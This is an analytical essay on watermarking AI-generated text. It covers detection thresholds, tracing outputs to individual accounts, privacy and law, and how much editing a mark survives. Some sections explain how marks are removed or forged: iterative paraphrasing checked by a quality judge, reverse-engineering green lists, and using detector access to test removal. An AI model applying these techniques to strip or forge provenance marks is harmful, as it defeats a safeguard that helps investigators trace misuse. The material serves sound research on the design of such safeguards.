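An investigator who searches widely will mostly encounter unmarked text. Suppose a search covers a million documents, 1% of which carry the mark. In the test by Nemecek and colleagues on 400-token passages from Gemma, the detector caught 59% of marked passages at a 1% false positive rate. At those rates, it would correctly flag 5,900 of the 10,000 marked documents and wrongly flag 9,900 of the 990,000 unmarked ones, so only 37% of the flagged documents would carry the mark.

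The same flag supports a much stronger conclusion when there is already good reason for suspicion. A marked document is 59 times as likely to trigger the flag as an unmarked one, so a flag multiplies the odds that a document is marked by 59. In the search, the odds go from 1:99 to 59:99. If leaked messages had already made it 50% likely that the clinic report came from the model, the odds would go from 1:1 to 59:1, a probability of 98%. The prior suspicion must come from evidence other than the detector, because an investigator who became suspicious only after seeing the flag would be counting it twice.

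Anthropic writes that someone with the key can assign a probability that the model produced a given text. Calculating that probability requires both the detector's score and an estimate of how common marked text is among the documents in question.

A stricter threshold removes most of the false flags. At a false positive rate of one in a million, the search would produce about one false flag. But the average marked and unmarked scores in the Gemma test are only about 2.55 standard deviations apart, and the new threshold lies 4.75 standard deviations above the average unmarked score. Nearly every flag would be correct, but the detector would find only about 1.4% of the marked documents, or 140 of the 10,000.

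Longer texts would restore the detection rate to 59%. If the distance between the scores grows with the square root of the length, this takes about 1,500 tokens, but it probably needs more. Between 200 and 400 tokens, the square-root rule predicts that the distance grows by 41%, while the detection rates on Gemma imply growth of only about 25%. Some long passages also carry a weak mark because their entropy is low.

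It is also hard to confirm that a detector's false positive rate on real text is one in a million. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher, a provider would need to test about three million independent unmarked texts and find no false positives. An easier check is to score each text under many keys that the provider has never used. Any match with these keys must be a false positive, and texts that often match them probably contain the kind of repetition that causes false positives. The provider can also run this check on the disputed text.

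### One mark, two thresholds

The detector computes one score. A developer can compare it with one threshold to filter training data, and an investigator can compare it with a much higher threshold to attribute harm. The provider therefore doesn't have to choose between a strict and a lenient threshold when it embeds the mark, and the two uses don't directly conflict over error rates.

Using one strict threshold for both purposes would make the filter almost useless. In a corpus where 10% of the text is human, a filter with a 10% false positive rate multiplies the effective amount of human text by 4.5. With a false positive rate of one in a million, the factor is only about 1.01, because the filter lets through nearly all of the marked text.

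The table shows how much marked text each threshold would find, based on the Gemma result and the square-root rule. The last column is the threshold for naming one of ten million accounts.

| Length in tokens | 10% false positives (filter) | 1% | One in a million (presence of the mark) | One in ten trillion (each account) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 90% | 59% | 1.4% | Almost none |
| About 1,500 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 59% | 0.9% |
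| About 3,500 | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% | 59% |

Setting separate thresholds for filtering and attribution doesn't add evidence to a short text. With this mark, a 400-token post is usually long enough to filter but almost never long enough to attribute. The provider could strengthen the mark, and doubling the distance between marked and unmarked scores would help as much as quadrupling the length. Both uses would benefit, but attribution of short texts needs it more, because the filter already works tolerably well with a gentle mark. If the stronger mark makes the writing worse, it does so for every user in order to let investigators trace a few texts.

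When filtering and attribution share a watermark, a developer may also store the label "AI-generated" with a document because it passed the filter's threshold, and someone else may later misuse the label as an accusation. If one human document in ten gets that label, the label is very poor evidence against a student or an author. Storing the document's score and length and the filter's threshold with the label would make this mistake less likely.

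### Naming one account among millions

A provider can trace accounts with an ordinary zero-bit mark by giving each account its own key. An investigator runs the detector on an output once for each key and attributes the output to the account with the highest score, if that score passes the threshold. Aremu, Zhang and Lukas (2026), in *Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive*, tested this with twelve watermarking methods, nine for text and three for images. With 16 key-holders and a 1% false positive rate for each key, every method traced at least 96% of outputs to the right key-holder.

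That error rate would be unworkable for a large provider. An unmarked text has a 1% chance of matching each account, so with ten million accounts it would match about 100,000. In work on images, *Spread them Apart* (Pautov, Ivanov and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that the chance of wrongly naming anyone is at most the sum of the chances for the individual users, even when those chances are not independent. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) derives a similar result for text, with a bound on false positives that rises with the number of keys.

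To keep the overall chance of a false accusation at one in a million, a provider with ten million accounts needs a false-accusation rate of one in ten trillion per account, which raises the threshold from 4.75 to 7.35 standard deviations. With the mark from the Gemma test, detecting 59% of texts would then take about 3,500 tokens, or roughly 2,600 English words, a length that few emails, reviews or posts reach.

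An investigator may be able to combine shorter texts. Nine posts of 400 tokens each together contain enough text if other evidence, such as a shared login, shows that they came from one source. The investigator has to decide which posts to combine before seeing their scores, because picking the nine highest-scoring posts out of a hundred would make an innocent account look guilty.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models*, prove that the length of text needed to identify one of N users grows only with the logarithm of N, so each doubling of the user base adds the same number of tokens. They confirmed this on GPT-2, an old and small model, with a green-list watermark. The detector needed 16 tokens to identify the right user half of the time among 256 users, and 61 tokens among 268 million.

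Those lengths are short because the mark was strong and GPT-2 had many choices for each token. With the right key, 62% of the tokens were green, compared with 25% under any other key. By the arithmetic used above, each token provided more than 40 times as much evidence as a token in the Gemma test. Most of the 3,500 tokens are therefore needed because the mark is gentle and the model is more predictable.

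Li and colleagues also calculate the minimum amount of text that could suffice when the watermark doesn't change the model's probabilities. In the scheme they use for the proof, the key determines the whole text, so another account's key would produce the same text with the same probability as the unmarked model. GPT-2's entropy corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 45 per token. Eight such tokens have a combined probability of about 1 in 17 trillion, which would be enough to identify one of ten million accounts at the strict standard.

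In practice, nobody can expect to get near that figure. The decoder has to know the model's exact probabilities, and it requires a perfect match, so changing one word defeats it. Li and colleagues leave open whether a scheme that survives edits could achieve the same rate. They also warn against a decoder that names any account whose key fits the text. A short, predictable text fits many keys, and on GPT-2 this decoder would need 1.6 times as many tokens to protect innocent users equally well.

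Researchers have disagreed about whether tracing content to a user is harder than detecting it. *Watermark-based Attribution of AI-Generated Content* (2024) concludes that correctly detected content will also be correctly attributed. But in a simulation by Li and colleagues with 4,096 users, the detector caught 99% of marked texts at a length where it identified the right user only 28% of the time. The two results are compatible. If the detection threshold is strict enough to protect every user, a text that passes it usually contains enough evidence to identify one. With a looser threshold, many texts can be detected but not traced.

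### Embedding an account number

Checking ten million keys takes time, so most recent schemes use one key and hide a message in the text instead. A 24-bit message has 16.8 million possible values, enough to identify ten million accounts. *PIVOT* (2026) points out that a detector for such a scheme can miss the watermark or confuse the true message with one of the many other possible messages.

*PURA* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) embeds a message without changing the model's probabilities. If the model gives "big" a probability of 60% and "large" 40%, the software lays the words along a line from 0 to 1, with "big" covering the part up to 0.6 and "large" covering the rest. Ordinary sampling picks a random point on the line and outputs the word that covers it. PURA instead computes the point from the key and the previous two tokens, then shifts it by an amount that depends on the message.

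If the computed point is 0.10 and the next message bit is 0, PURA adds 0.25 to get 0.35, which selects the word "big". If the bit is 1, it adds 0.75 to get 0.85, which selects "large". Points that pass 1 wrap around to 0. Every starting point is equally likely, so every shifted point is too, and each word keeps its original probability.

The decoder recomputes the point 0.10, reads the word "large" and counts this as evidence for a 1. A single word is weak evidence, so the decoder adds up the evidence from all the tokens assigned to each bit. PURA skips tokens where few next tokens are plausible, and embeds up to three bits at once where many are. Parity bits let the decoder detect some errors and correct the bit with the weakest evidence.

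Unlike the simpler detectors, PURA's decoder needs the model's probabilities, but a smaller model from the same family can supply them. Guo and colleagues generated 200-token texts with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, decoded them with a 3-billion-parameter one, and recovered a complete 36-bit message from 91.7% of them.

In the same test, an earlier scheme, *StealthInk* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), recovered only 0.5% of the messages. *StealthInk* uses the message to choose which part of the vocabulary to suppress, and raises the probabilities of other words to compensate. For each bit, the decoder picks the value whose suppressed words appear least often. With 24 bits in 200 tokens, the decoder got 87% of the bits right.

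One wrong bit in an account number makes it match another account or none. At 87% bit accuracy, the decoder would recover all 24 bits only about 4% of the time if errors were independent. The share of complete messages recovered is therefore more useful for comparing schemes, but some papers don't report it.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking for Large Language Models*, accept some change to the model's probabilities and try to limit the damage. Their method, MajorMark, divides the vocabulary into as many groups as the message has bits. In the message 110111, most bits are 1, so MajorMark favours the five groups that correspond to the 1s. The decoder counts the tokens from each group to identify the groups that appear too often. MajorMark always favours at least half of the vocabulary, which leaves the model more good words to choose from than a short green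 list would.

With 32 bits in 500 tokens and a moderate bias, MajorMark got 97% of the bits right, and an improved version got 98%. Each 500-token sample combined two answers from one user. The main tests simulated only 20 users and the larger ones 100, so they provide no direct evidence about false accusations among millions of users. Accuracy can also depend on the model. In the larger tests, StealthInk got 84% of the bits right on Llama-3.1-8B but 49% on Qwen3-8B, no better than chance.

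For short texts such as reviews, *Look It Up* (Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk, 2026) turns each 24-bit account number into a 127-bit codeword and embeds one bit per token. Any two codewords differ in at least 35 places, so the decoder can find the right one even if 17 bits are wrong. It compares the bits it reads with all 16.8 million codewords in a few thousandths of a second. Some earlier methods had to test every message against the text, and the paper cites one that took about eight hours for a 32-bit message.

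| Scheme | Message and length | Bits correct | Complete messages recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| StealthInk (Jiang and colleagues) | 24 bits in 200 tokens | 87% | About 4%, if errors are independent |
| Improved MajorMark (Xu and colleagues) | 32 bits in 500 tokens | 98% | About half, if errors are independent |
| PURA (Guo and colleagues) | 36 bits in 200 tokens | 99% | 92% |
| Codebook (Janas and colleagues) | 24 bits in 127 tokens | Not comparable | 98–100% on base models, 62–96% on instruction-tuned ones |

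The codebook scheme needs only a short text because its mark is very strong. The software multiplies the odds of the favoured words by about 400 and then always picks the top word. A language model gave marked and unmarked texts similar ratings, but the marked texts had higher perplexity. Results were worse on instruction-tuned models, which resemble the chatbots people use, because these models often give one word such a high probability that the bias doesn't change the choice.

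### When every text yields a name

A decoder that always returns a message will return one even for unwatermarked text. According to *CORE-BREW* (2026), accepting any valid message inflates a detector's false positive rate, while accepting only designated messages can control it.

A longer message makes it less likely that unmarked text will be attributed to a customer. A 36-bit message has 69 billion possible values. If ten million of them belong to accounts and unmarked text decodes to a random value, about 1 unmarked text in 7,000 will decode to a customer's account. Reducing this rate to one in a million requires 44 bits, about 20 more than it takes to number the accounts. The decoder can also require a minimum level of confidence before it returns a name.

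Janas and colleagues use a confidence threshold of this kind, but they tested it only at false positive rates of up to 1%. In theory, their scheme could achieve a much lower rate. If unmarked text produced perfectly random bits, a decoder that compared them position by position and allowed 22 errors out of 127 would wrongly name an account for about 3 in ten million unmarked texts. Real text repeats itself, so the true rate could be far higher. A decoder that also tolerates inserted and deleted words would have to allow fewer errors, because it gives random text more ways to match.

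Longer messages also make the mark harder to detect. In the StealthInk tests, at a 1% false positive rate, Jiang and colleagues detected 85% of marked 200-token texts with a 24-bit message but only 62% with a 48-bit message. This matters for filtering, which only requires detecting the mark. Li and colleagues prove that the user's identity and any other message share the same limited capacity for information, so including a timestamp or model version leaves less room for the account number. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* proposes reserving some tokens to show only that the text is marked. That would give a filter a simple signal, but the reserved tokens could no longer help identify the account.

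### Texts with more than one author

The calculations so far assume that the model chose every word, but many texts mix human and AI writing. The mark in a mixed text reflects how many of the words the model chose, which can be very different from its share of the ideas. Anthropic warns that if Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, there may be too few corrections for the mark to be detected. Someone could also get a detailed plan for a smear campaign from a chatbot and write it up in their own words, which would leave no mark in the published text.

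Human text also dilutes the signal. If a 12,000-token document contains one marked passage of 400 tokens, the mark from the Gemma test would move the overall score by less than half a standard deviation. A detector can instead look for the passage by scoring many shorter stretches. *TextSeal* (2026) describes a mark and detector that could find such a passage with a false positive rate below 1 in 10,000. It also worked when the marked text was in up to three pieces. However, the passages came from settings chosen to make the mark strong, and the result falls short of the one-in-a-million standard. Scoring more stretches also makes a false positive more likely, so the detector has to correct for the number it scores.

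*Efficiently Identifying Watermarked Segments in Mixed-Source Texts* (2024) addresses the same problem in documents that are 10% marked, and *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts* (2025) estimates how much of a document is marked. That estimate is useful for labelling training data, but which part is marked matters more to an investigator.

Suppose the clinic report began as a harmless 400-token article from a chatbot, and someone added one sentence about hidden deaths. The whole article may be detectable, but the false sentence is only about 20 tokens long. Even if the model had written that sentence, the detector from the Gemma test would find a mark in text that short only about 4% of the time at a 1% false positive rate. The mark therefore could not establish who wrote the harmful sentence. Li and colleagues explain that a green-list mark exists only in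 the statistics of the whole passage, so nobody can point to the words that carry it.

A provider could record some of the missing information when it generates the text. *Token-Level Attribution of Multi-Mode LLM Watermarks* (2026) considers separate keys for polishing a human draft and for writing from scratch, and counts a wrong label as an error even when the detector correctly finds a mark. Using two keys would double the number of candidates, which would require only slightly longer text. The keys would help with the second of the four claims, but only as far as the provider can tell the two kinds of request apart. For example, a user could paste in a harmful outline, call it a draft and ask for polishing.

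### Privacy and the law

Account marks also let people track users who have done nothing wrong. An activist might use a chatbot to edit both a blog under her own name and an anonymous one about the government. If her account has a permanent key, anyone with the detector and the list of accounts can connect the two blogs. Aremu and colleagues warn that an authority could receive this access for one investigation and keep using it afterwards.

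Outsiders may be able to link a text to its source without a key. Aremu and colleagues trained a classifier on up to 4,000 texts from each of 16 sources, which all used a green-list watermark but with different keys. The classifier then identified the source of new texts 73% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing. Accuracy reached 91% for images with a different watermark. It fell to roughly chance when there was no watermark or when all the sources shared a key, so the classifier must have learned the watermarks themselves.

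This second danger is less certain than the first. Few people publish thousands of AI-generated texts under a known name, and with 100 texts from each source the classifier was right only 11% of the time. The green-list method also changes the model's word choices consistently. Watermarks that preserve the model's probabilities may give a classifier much less to learn from, but Aremu and colleagues didn't test that.

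Providers already log every request, but Aremu and colleagues argue that a mark still adds a privacy risk, because logs stay with the provider while a mark travels with the text and can be read by anyone who gets access to the detector. They accept using the mark for its intended purpose of tracing harmful content in an authorised investigation, but object to using the same access repeatedly to follow someone. This is a persuasive case for limiting access, but it doesn't show that account marks are never worthwhile.

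Sharing keys among accounts would protect privacy better. If a provider divided its ten million accounts among 1,000 keys, a match would point to a group of 10,000 accounts, and the investigator would need other evidence to narrow it down. With the mark from the Gemma test, identifying the group would take about 2,400 tokens, compared with 3,500 for a single account. Changing the keys regularly would also make it harder to link texts over time, as long as an observer can't see which old keys correspond to which new ones.

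The law gives providers little reason to put account numbers in text. The marks that the EU AI Act requires correspond to the first of the four claims. California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio. Zhao and colleagues explain that the provider's public detection tool must be able to read this disclosure. According to Barnes & Thornburg, the Act took effect in August 2026 and does not cover text. Aremu and colleagues note that the Act also restricts how providers disclose and keep personal provenance data. The EU's code of practice sets privacy safeguards for detection services. China's deep-synthesis provisions, which predate its current labelling measures, require a noticeable label on AI content that might mislead the public.

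An image or other file could carry an account number in its signed metadata, but Anthropic leaves user information out of that metadata too.

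## Choosing how much editing the mark must survive

Most of the detection rates so far come from unaltered model text. Crawlers and investigators often find a text only after people have altered it, and the alterations fall into three groups. Ordinary handling means copying, excerpting, converting files, removing duplicates and compressing images. Honest rewriting means editing, translating or summarising a text for reasons unrelated to the mark. Deliberate removal means changing a text to evade the detector.

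A training-data filter has to cope with ordinary handling in nearly every document and honest rewriting in many. It encounters deliberate removal only where someone profits from passing AI text off as human, as a supplier of "human-written" training data might. An investigator has to deal with all three, and the people the investigator most wants to find have the most reason to remove the mark.

### Copying, excerpting and compressing

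A text mark lies in the choice and order of the words, so it survives any handling that preserves them. Anthropic says that its mark adds no hidden characters, and according to Nemecek and colleagues, outside inspection has so far supported this. Pasting the text into a plain file or retyping it therefore leaves the mark intact. When a developer removes duplicates, the remaining copy scores the same as the deleted ones. If a cleaning program cuts an advert out of the middle of a page, the detector loses only the few tokens after the cut, because their preceding context has changed.

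Excerpting weakens detection more because it shortens the text. By the Gemma results, quoting half of a 400-token answer word for word lowers the chance of detection from 59% to 39% at a 1% false positive rate. Other marks may be easier to detect in short excerpts. *TextSeal*, which used a different model, reports detecting 63% of answers in five languages at a 0.1% false positive rate, even though the answers averaged only about 150 tokens.

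Ordinary handling does more damage to marks in images, because websites routinely compress, resize and crop them. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024), which summarises a workshop that Google held with two universities, reports that JPEG compression, the usual method for photographs, removes marks made with older, hand-designed techniques. Marks made by neural networks can survive it, because developers can compress or crop the marked images during training so that the decoder learns to read the altered marks.

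Christodorescu and colleagues warn that watermarks become much less reliable when the false positive rate must stay at 1%, even against simple, everyday changes. They don't give detection rates, so anyone specifying an image watermark should ask for rates measured after the compression and resizing that large websites use.

### Editing a text

Changing one token also removes evidence from the tokens that follow it. SynthID-Text computes its pattern from the previous four tokens, so a token counts as evidence only if it and the four before it are unchanged. If an editor replaces 10% of the tokens at scattered points, 59% (0.9⁵) still count. The simplest green list uses only one previous token and would keep 81% (0.9²). A variant that uses the same green list at every position would keep 90%, but Nemecek and colleagues note that outsiders can reverse-engineer a fixed list more easily.

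The table applies this arithmetic to the Gemma result, again using the square-root rule for length. These rates are calculated on the assumption that replaced tokens are equivalent to ordinary unmarked text.

| Length in tokens | Tokens replaced | Found at 10% false positives (filter) | At 1% | At one in a million (attribution) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | None | 90% | 59% | 1.4% |
| 400 | 10% | 59% | 21% | Almost none |
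| 400 | 20% | 33% | 7% | Almost none |
| About 1,500 | None | Over 99% | Over 99% | 59% |
| About 1,500 | 10% | 95% | 73% | 3.5% |
| About 1,500 | 20% | 64% | 24% | About 0.1% |

A light edit that replaces one token in ten of a 1,500-token article barely affects the filter, but it cuts the investigator's detection rate from 59% to 3.5%. Filtering tolerates more editing because its threshold is looser, so a mark robust enough for filtering may still be far too fragile for attribution.

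Scattered edits are close to the worst case for detection, but many editors rewrite one sentence and leave the next alone, so their changes are clustered. Replacing a single run of 40 tokens in a 400-token passage removes only 44 tokens of evidence, and the filter would still detect about 84% of such passages.

A watermark survives more editing in a longer passage because each additional token adds evidence. If an edit leaves a share s of the signal in each token, the passage must be 1/s² times as long to be equally detectable. An edit that leaves 59% of the signal requires almost three times the length, and one that leaves half requires four times.

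*How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (Fernandez, Sander and colleagues, 2025) measured how evidence grows with length. A small Llama model rewrote excerpts from Dickens in sections while adding a mark. At 500 tokens, the chance of an equally high score in unmarked text was about 1 in 10¹⁹. That chance fell to about 1 in 10¹⁴⁹ at 1,500 tokens and 1 in 10¹⁹⁶ at 2,500, then hardly changed by 4,000. The experiment confirms that length helps, but it gives no reliable rate of growth because it used only five excerpts at each length and a much stronger mark than the one in the Gemma test.

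A better detector can also add margin without changing the text. *TextSeal* gives more weight to tokens where the model had more choice, which it estimates by running a language model over the text. For a typical 400-token answer, this weighting lowered the probability of a chance match from about 1 in 60,000 to about 1 in 160 million. By a normal approximation, that has the same effect as making the passage nearly twice as long. That result required the full 27-billion-parameter model that wrote the text. A compressed model with 0.8 billion parameters reached about 1 in 1.6 million and would be much more practical for a developer with billions of documents to check.

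### Paraphrase, translation and summary

A complete rewrite replaces most of the tokens, whatever its purpose. Nemecek and colleagues reviewed earlier tests and conclude that a paraphrase by a second model greatly weakens the mark and that translation destroys it. Anthropic similarly says that its mark survives light editing but not a complete rewrite. These statements aren't based on a single survival rate. Nemecek and colleagues point out that existing benchmarks use different text lengths, edits and false positive rates, so their results can't be compared directly.

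How much rewriting harms a filter depends on who does it. If a person puts a chatbot's draft into their own words, the mark disappears along with most of the chatbot's wording, and the developer may be happy to keep the result. If an unmarked model paraphrases the draft, the result is still AI text, and the filter misses it. If another company's marked model paraphrases it, the new mark replaces the old one. A developer who can run both companies' detectors loses little, but an investigator will find only the company whose model did the last rewrite.

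Translation matters most for languages with little text online, such as Tagalog in the 2011 study. A Tagalog filter cannot detect the mark in an English page after translation, so the translation system has to add its own.

Summaries have the same problem, and it is worse because they are also short. A 100-word summary of a marked report consists mostly of new words, and even if a marked model wrote it, the detector has little text to test.

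### Finding a marked passage in a longer document

When people paste AI text into their own writing, the human text dilutes the mark. In the *TextSeal* experiments, which hid 400 marked tokens in Wikipedia text, a test of the whole document no longer detected the mark at the 1% level once the document exceeded about 4,000 tokens.

*TextSeal* therefore also scores overlapping windows. Window lengths start at 64 tokens and double from there, and each window overlaps half of the previous one of the same length. A 12,000-token document has about 750 windows. The detector picks the one with the strongest evidence and multiplies that window's probability of a chance match by 750 to correct for the number of tries. To find several passages, it blanks out the best window and searches again, up to five times, with a larger correction for each additional passage.

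In an 8,000-token document, the search worked with three pieces, but detection weakened with five pieces of about 80 tokens each because each piece carried too little evidence to offset the correction.

Searching a document for marked passages helps a filter because a developer can remove or label one passage and keep the human writing around it. For an investigator, the search means that more marked text is needed to keep the same false positive rate. *TextSeal*'s correction for the search includes a factor of three because it takes the best of three search strategies, and in a 12,000-token document the total correction for a single window is about 2,250. To keep the overall false positive rate at one in a million, the window's own rate must be about 1 in 2 billion, which takes about 1.6 times as much marked text as it would without the correction. Once the detector has flagged a document,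 it drops the correction and uses a looser rule to draw the boundaries of the marked passages, so a highlighted sentence is much weaker evidence than the flag on the document.

### The argument that no mark can resist removal

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes weak marks from strong ones. A weak mark survives a specified set of changes, which must at least include plain copying. A strong mark would survive anything an attacker with limited computing power could do without seriously harming the quality of the content. The paper proves that strong marks are impossible under two assumptions about the attacker's capabilities.

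One is a way to check whether an altered text is still as good an answer to the original request. The other is a source of small rewrites that are acceptable reasonably often. Repeating these rewrites must also be able to turn any good answer into any other in a practical amount of time.

Given these, the attacker makes small changes one at a time and keeps only the versions that the judge accepts. After enough changes, the text is still a good answer, but its wording no longer depends on the starting text. The key influenced only the starting text, so the final version matches the key no more often than text written without it, and the detector will flag it only at its false positive rate. The attacker needs neither the key nor any knowledge of how the mark works.

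Someone removing a watermark can change the meaning of the text, as long as the result still serves their purpose. For example, a student who wants to hide the use of a chatbot can turn the watermarked essay into a different one that would get the same grade.

Zhang and colleagues defend both assumptions. They argue that checking an answer should be no harder than writing one, so a model that writes good text should be able to judge it. They also argue that a mark requires many good answers to choose from, so a request with only one good answer, which an attacker could not rewrite, could not carry a mark either. They expect attacks to become more effective as models improve, because better models will be better at judging text.

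Marks can still survive ordinary editing. The proof assumes someone who keeps making changes until the starting text no longer matters, and an editor who corrects the grammar stops long before that. The proof also doesn't rule out weak marks, which are all a filter needs against copying and light editing.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the attack on text from Llama 2 7B. For texts with a green-list mark, it lowered the average score from 6.2 to 1.6 standard deviations above that of unmarked text, just under the threshold for a 5% false positive rate. Average scores for two other text marks fell to 1.5 and 0.7. GPT-4 rated the altered texts only slightly worse than the originals. The attack also removed two image marks, including Stable Signature, with minor loss of quality.

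The average was just below the threshold, so roughly half of the green-list texts were probably still above it. A filter that accepted 10% false positives would catch more than half of them. An investigator who accepted only one false positive in a million would need a threshold of 4.75 and would catch almost none. So even this attack, designed to defeat any mark, would damage attribution much more than it would damage filtering.

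### Testing the assumptions

*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the two assumptions hold in practice. The researchers used Llama 3.1 70B to generate 270 marked texts, such as 500-word news articles, with three watermarks. One was a green list, and the other two used the meaning of the preceding text to better survive paraphrase.

To find out whether repeated rewriting removes the traces of a text's origin, researchers took two answers to the same prompt, altered one of them up to 1,000 times, and asked language models which answer the altered text came from. The models chose correctly in all 4,555 tests, although the last few required a stronger model. The researchers also collected 795 human verdicts on altered texts to test the automatic judges that approve or reject such texts. The best judge had an F1 score of 77%, which reflects both wrong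 approvals and wrong rejections. Its mistakes could therefore build up over hundreds of alterations.

On average, the attacks removed the mark from 26% of texts, but the figure dropped to about 10% when people checked whether the texts had kept their quality. Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that watermarks are far more robust than the theory suggests.

Their evidence supports the narrower conclusion that complete forgetting is enough to remove a mark but isn't necessary. A text can lose its mark while its subject and structure still reveal where it came from, and this must have happened in the 26% of cases where removal worked. The average also combines better and worse attacks, and a real attacker would use the best one.

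The result also depends on the detection threshold. Harel-Canada and colleagues compared each altered text with the usual range of scores for unmarked text, but an attacker who only has to get below a one-in-a-million threshold has an easier task. The judges used in the test are also now dated, and Zhang and colleagues predicted that judges would improve as models did. The 10% figure is good evidence that removing the mark took a lot of work in 2025, but a provider shouldn't treat it as a lasting limit.

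Repeated attempts could considerably raise an attacker's chance of success. If each try succeeded 10% of the time independently of the others, at least one of ten tries would succeed about two times in three. But the attacker would also need to know which attempt had worked, and that depends on who can run the detector.

### What a removable mark is good for

Christodorescu and colleagues conclude that no existing mark works against a powerful attacker in every setting, and they look for uses that don't need that much robustness, such as avoiding feedback loops in which models train on AI output. They also suggest settings where removing the mark would defeat the attacker's purpose. For example, an image mark that fails when someone mirrors the picture can still protect a scanned document, because a mirrored document is useless.

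This describes filtering well, except for suppliers who profit from hiding AI text. A removable mark may still be useful against harm. Zhang and colleagues themselves say that weak marks can make it more expensive or inconvenient to produce misinformation or cheat on assignments. Zhao and colleagues similarly call watermarks "not a silver bullet" but still valuable against deception.

The extra effort of removing the mark matters more for some kinds of misuse than others. A student who pastes in an essay the night before a deadline may not bother to remove it. Someone running a propaganda campaign will take more trouble, but has to succeed with nearly every post. If removal fails for 5% of 1,000 long articles, 50 still carry the mark, and investigators may need only a few of them to connect the campaign to a provider. A person who wants to publish one false report about a clinic has to succeed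 only once and can work on it for days.

There is also a limit to how much work a watermark can impose on an attacker. Harel-Canada and colleagues note that an attacker with an equally good unmarked model doesn't need to remove the mark, because that model can write the text again. A mark can therefore deter only people who want something that the unmarked models available to them can't provide.

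This makes the absence of a mark nearly worthless as evidence in an investigation. If a detector finds nothing in the clinic report, a person or another model may have written it, or the author may have rewritten the model's text. An investigator should treat a detected mark as a lead and never use a negative result to clear anyone.

### When people have good reasons to remove a mark

Some people have a legitimate interest in removing the mark. The easiest case is a developer that buys synthetic training data, such as 100,000 generated maths problems, and doesn't want its own filter to discard them. It can exempt the data by keeping a list of approved sources, which is simpler and safer than rewriting every problem to remove the mark. If the data later leak onto the web, other developers can still detect the mark. The buyer has a better reason to ask for unmarked data if training might pass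 the mark on to its own model.

Human text that picks up a mark when a model rephrases it is a harder case. Fernandez and colleagues had a model rephrase the scene in *A Christmas Carol* where Scrooge tells the ghost that it may be an undigested bit of beef. The new version keeps the scene and most of the dialogue, but unmarked text would score as high on the watermark test only about once in 60,000 times. A living author who asked a chatbot to polish such a scene could be accused of having a machine write it.

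That author could rewrite the scene by hand until the mark faded, but this would be a poor remedy because it would punish people for honest use of an editing tool and would work just as well for someone whose text came from a chatbot. Keeping the earlier drafts would help the author more, as would an "AI-edited" label where the provider knows it to be true.

Writers who need anonymity have the strongest claim to being able to remove the mark. An activist who blogs anonymously may have to remove an account mark for her own safety. But someone who sends anonymous threats could remove any mark that she can, and making the mark harder to remove would put her in more danger. Leaving out the account number protects her better, because she has much less to fear from a mark that shows only that a model was involved.

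Christodorescu and colleagues suggest that lawmakers consider the legal consequences of removing marks. A law that penalizes removal would have to depend on intent, because an activist, a novelist and a propagandist might all make the same edits.

Many people already want to remove watermarks. Nemecek and colleagues report that after Anthropic announced its watermark, a tool advertised as removing it received more than 10,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week, though nobody had published evidence that it worked. Most of the people who starred it were probably not planning any harm.

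Using the mark to attribute harm makes it less useful for filtering, whatever threshold is chosen. Filtering works because most people have no reason to remove the mark, but every accusation or account trace based on it gives them a reason. In the earlier example of a corpus that is 10% human, the 10% filter's gain of 4.5 would fall to 3.2 if people removed the mark from a tenth of the AI text, and to 2.5 if they removed it from a fifth. So a provider that wants developers to be able to filter its output has a practical reason, as well as a privacy reason, to keep account numbers out of the mark.

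## Deciding who may run the detector

Anyone trying to remove a watermark by rewriting the text can use a detector to check which version worked. Attribution therefore needs a detector that few people can run, whereas filtering training data requires every developer to be able to check trillions of tokens for every provider's watermark, using little compute.

A developer and an investigator can apply different thresholds to the same score, which resolves the conflict over error rates. The conflict over access is harder to resolve, because a provider that opens its detector to developers also opens it to anyone who can pose as a developer.

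A detector that returns a score reveals more than one that returns only a yes or no, because the score shows whether an edit has weakened the watermark even when the text is still above the threshold. An investigator can manage with a yes or no at a stated false positive rate, but a developer wants the score so they can give suspect documents less weight in training instead of deleting them.

### Forged marks

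Anyone who holds the key can write text that carries the watermark. Some forgers may not need the key, since a person who has reverse-engineered a fixed green list can write with that list.

A forged watermark can lead investigators to blame an innocent provider. A strict detection threshold doesn't prevent this, because the false positive rate covers only chance matches, and a good forgery can score as high as genuine output. An investigator who finds a strong mark in the clinic report still has to consider who else could have put it there, which depends on how many people have had the key.

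Forged watermarks make the filter throw human writing out of a training set. Text has some protection because the watermark lies in the choice of words, so a forger can't mark somebody else's article without rewording it, and the original stays unmarked. But if a developer removes near-duplicates before running the detector, the deduplication program may keep the marked copy and delete the original, and the filter then deletes the copy too. Running the detector first avoids this. Images are more exposed because a forger can add a watermark to a picture without visibly changing it.

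The EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) requires the companies that sign it to assess how well their marks resist both copying and removal, but it sets no numerical standard for either.

### Four ways to share a detector

A provider can answer detection queries from anyone, answer only organisations it has vetted, join other providers in a shared service, or use a watermark that anyone can verify but only the provider can make.

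| Arrangement | Who can filter | Who can accuse | Who can contest a finding | What leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider keeps the key and answers anyone | Anyone, up to the query limit | Anyone | Anyone can repeat the test, but only the provider can check the calculation | Each answer helps people remove the mark, and the provider sees the texts |
| Provider answers vetted organisations | Whoever the provider admits | Police, media, universities and other vetted bodies | The accused needs a vetted body's help | Less, if every vetted body guards its access |
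| Providers share a service | Any developer the service admits, with one query for all marks | Whoever the service admits | The service can retest without relying on one provider | A breach can affect every member |
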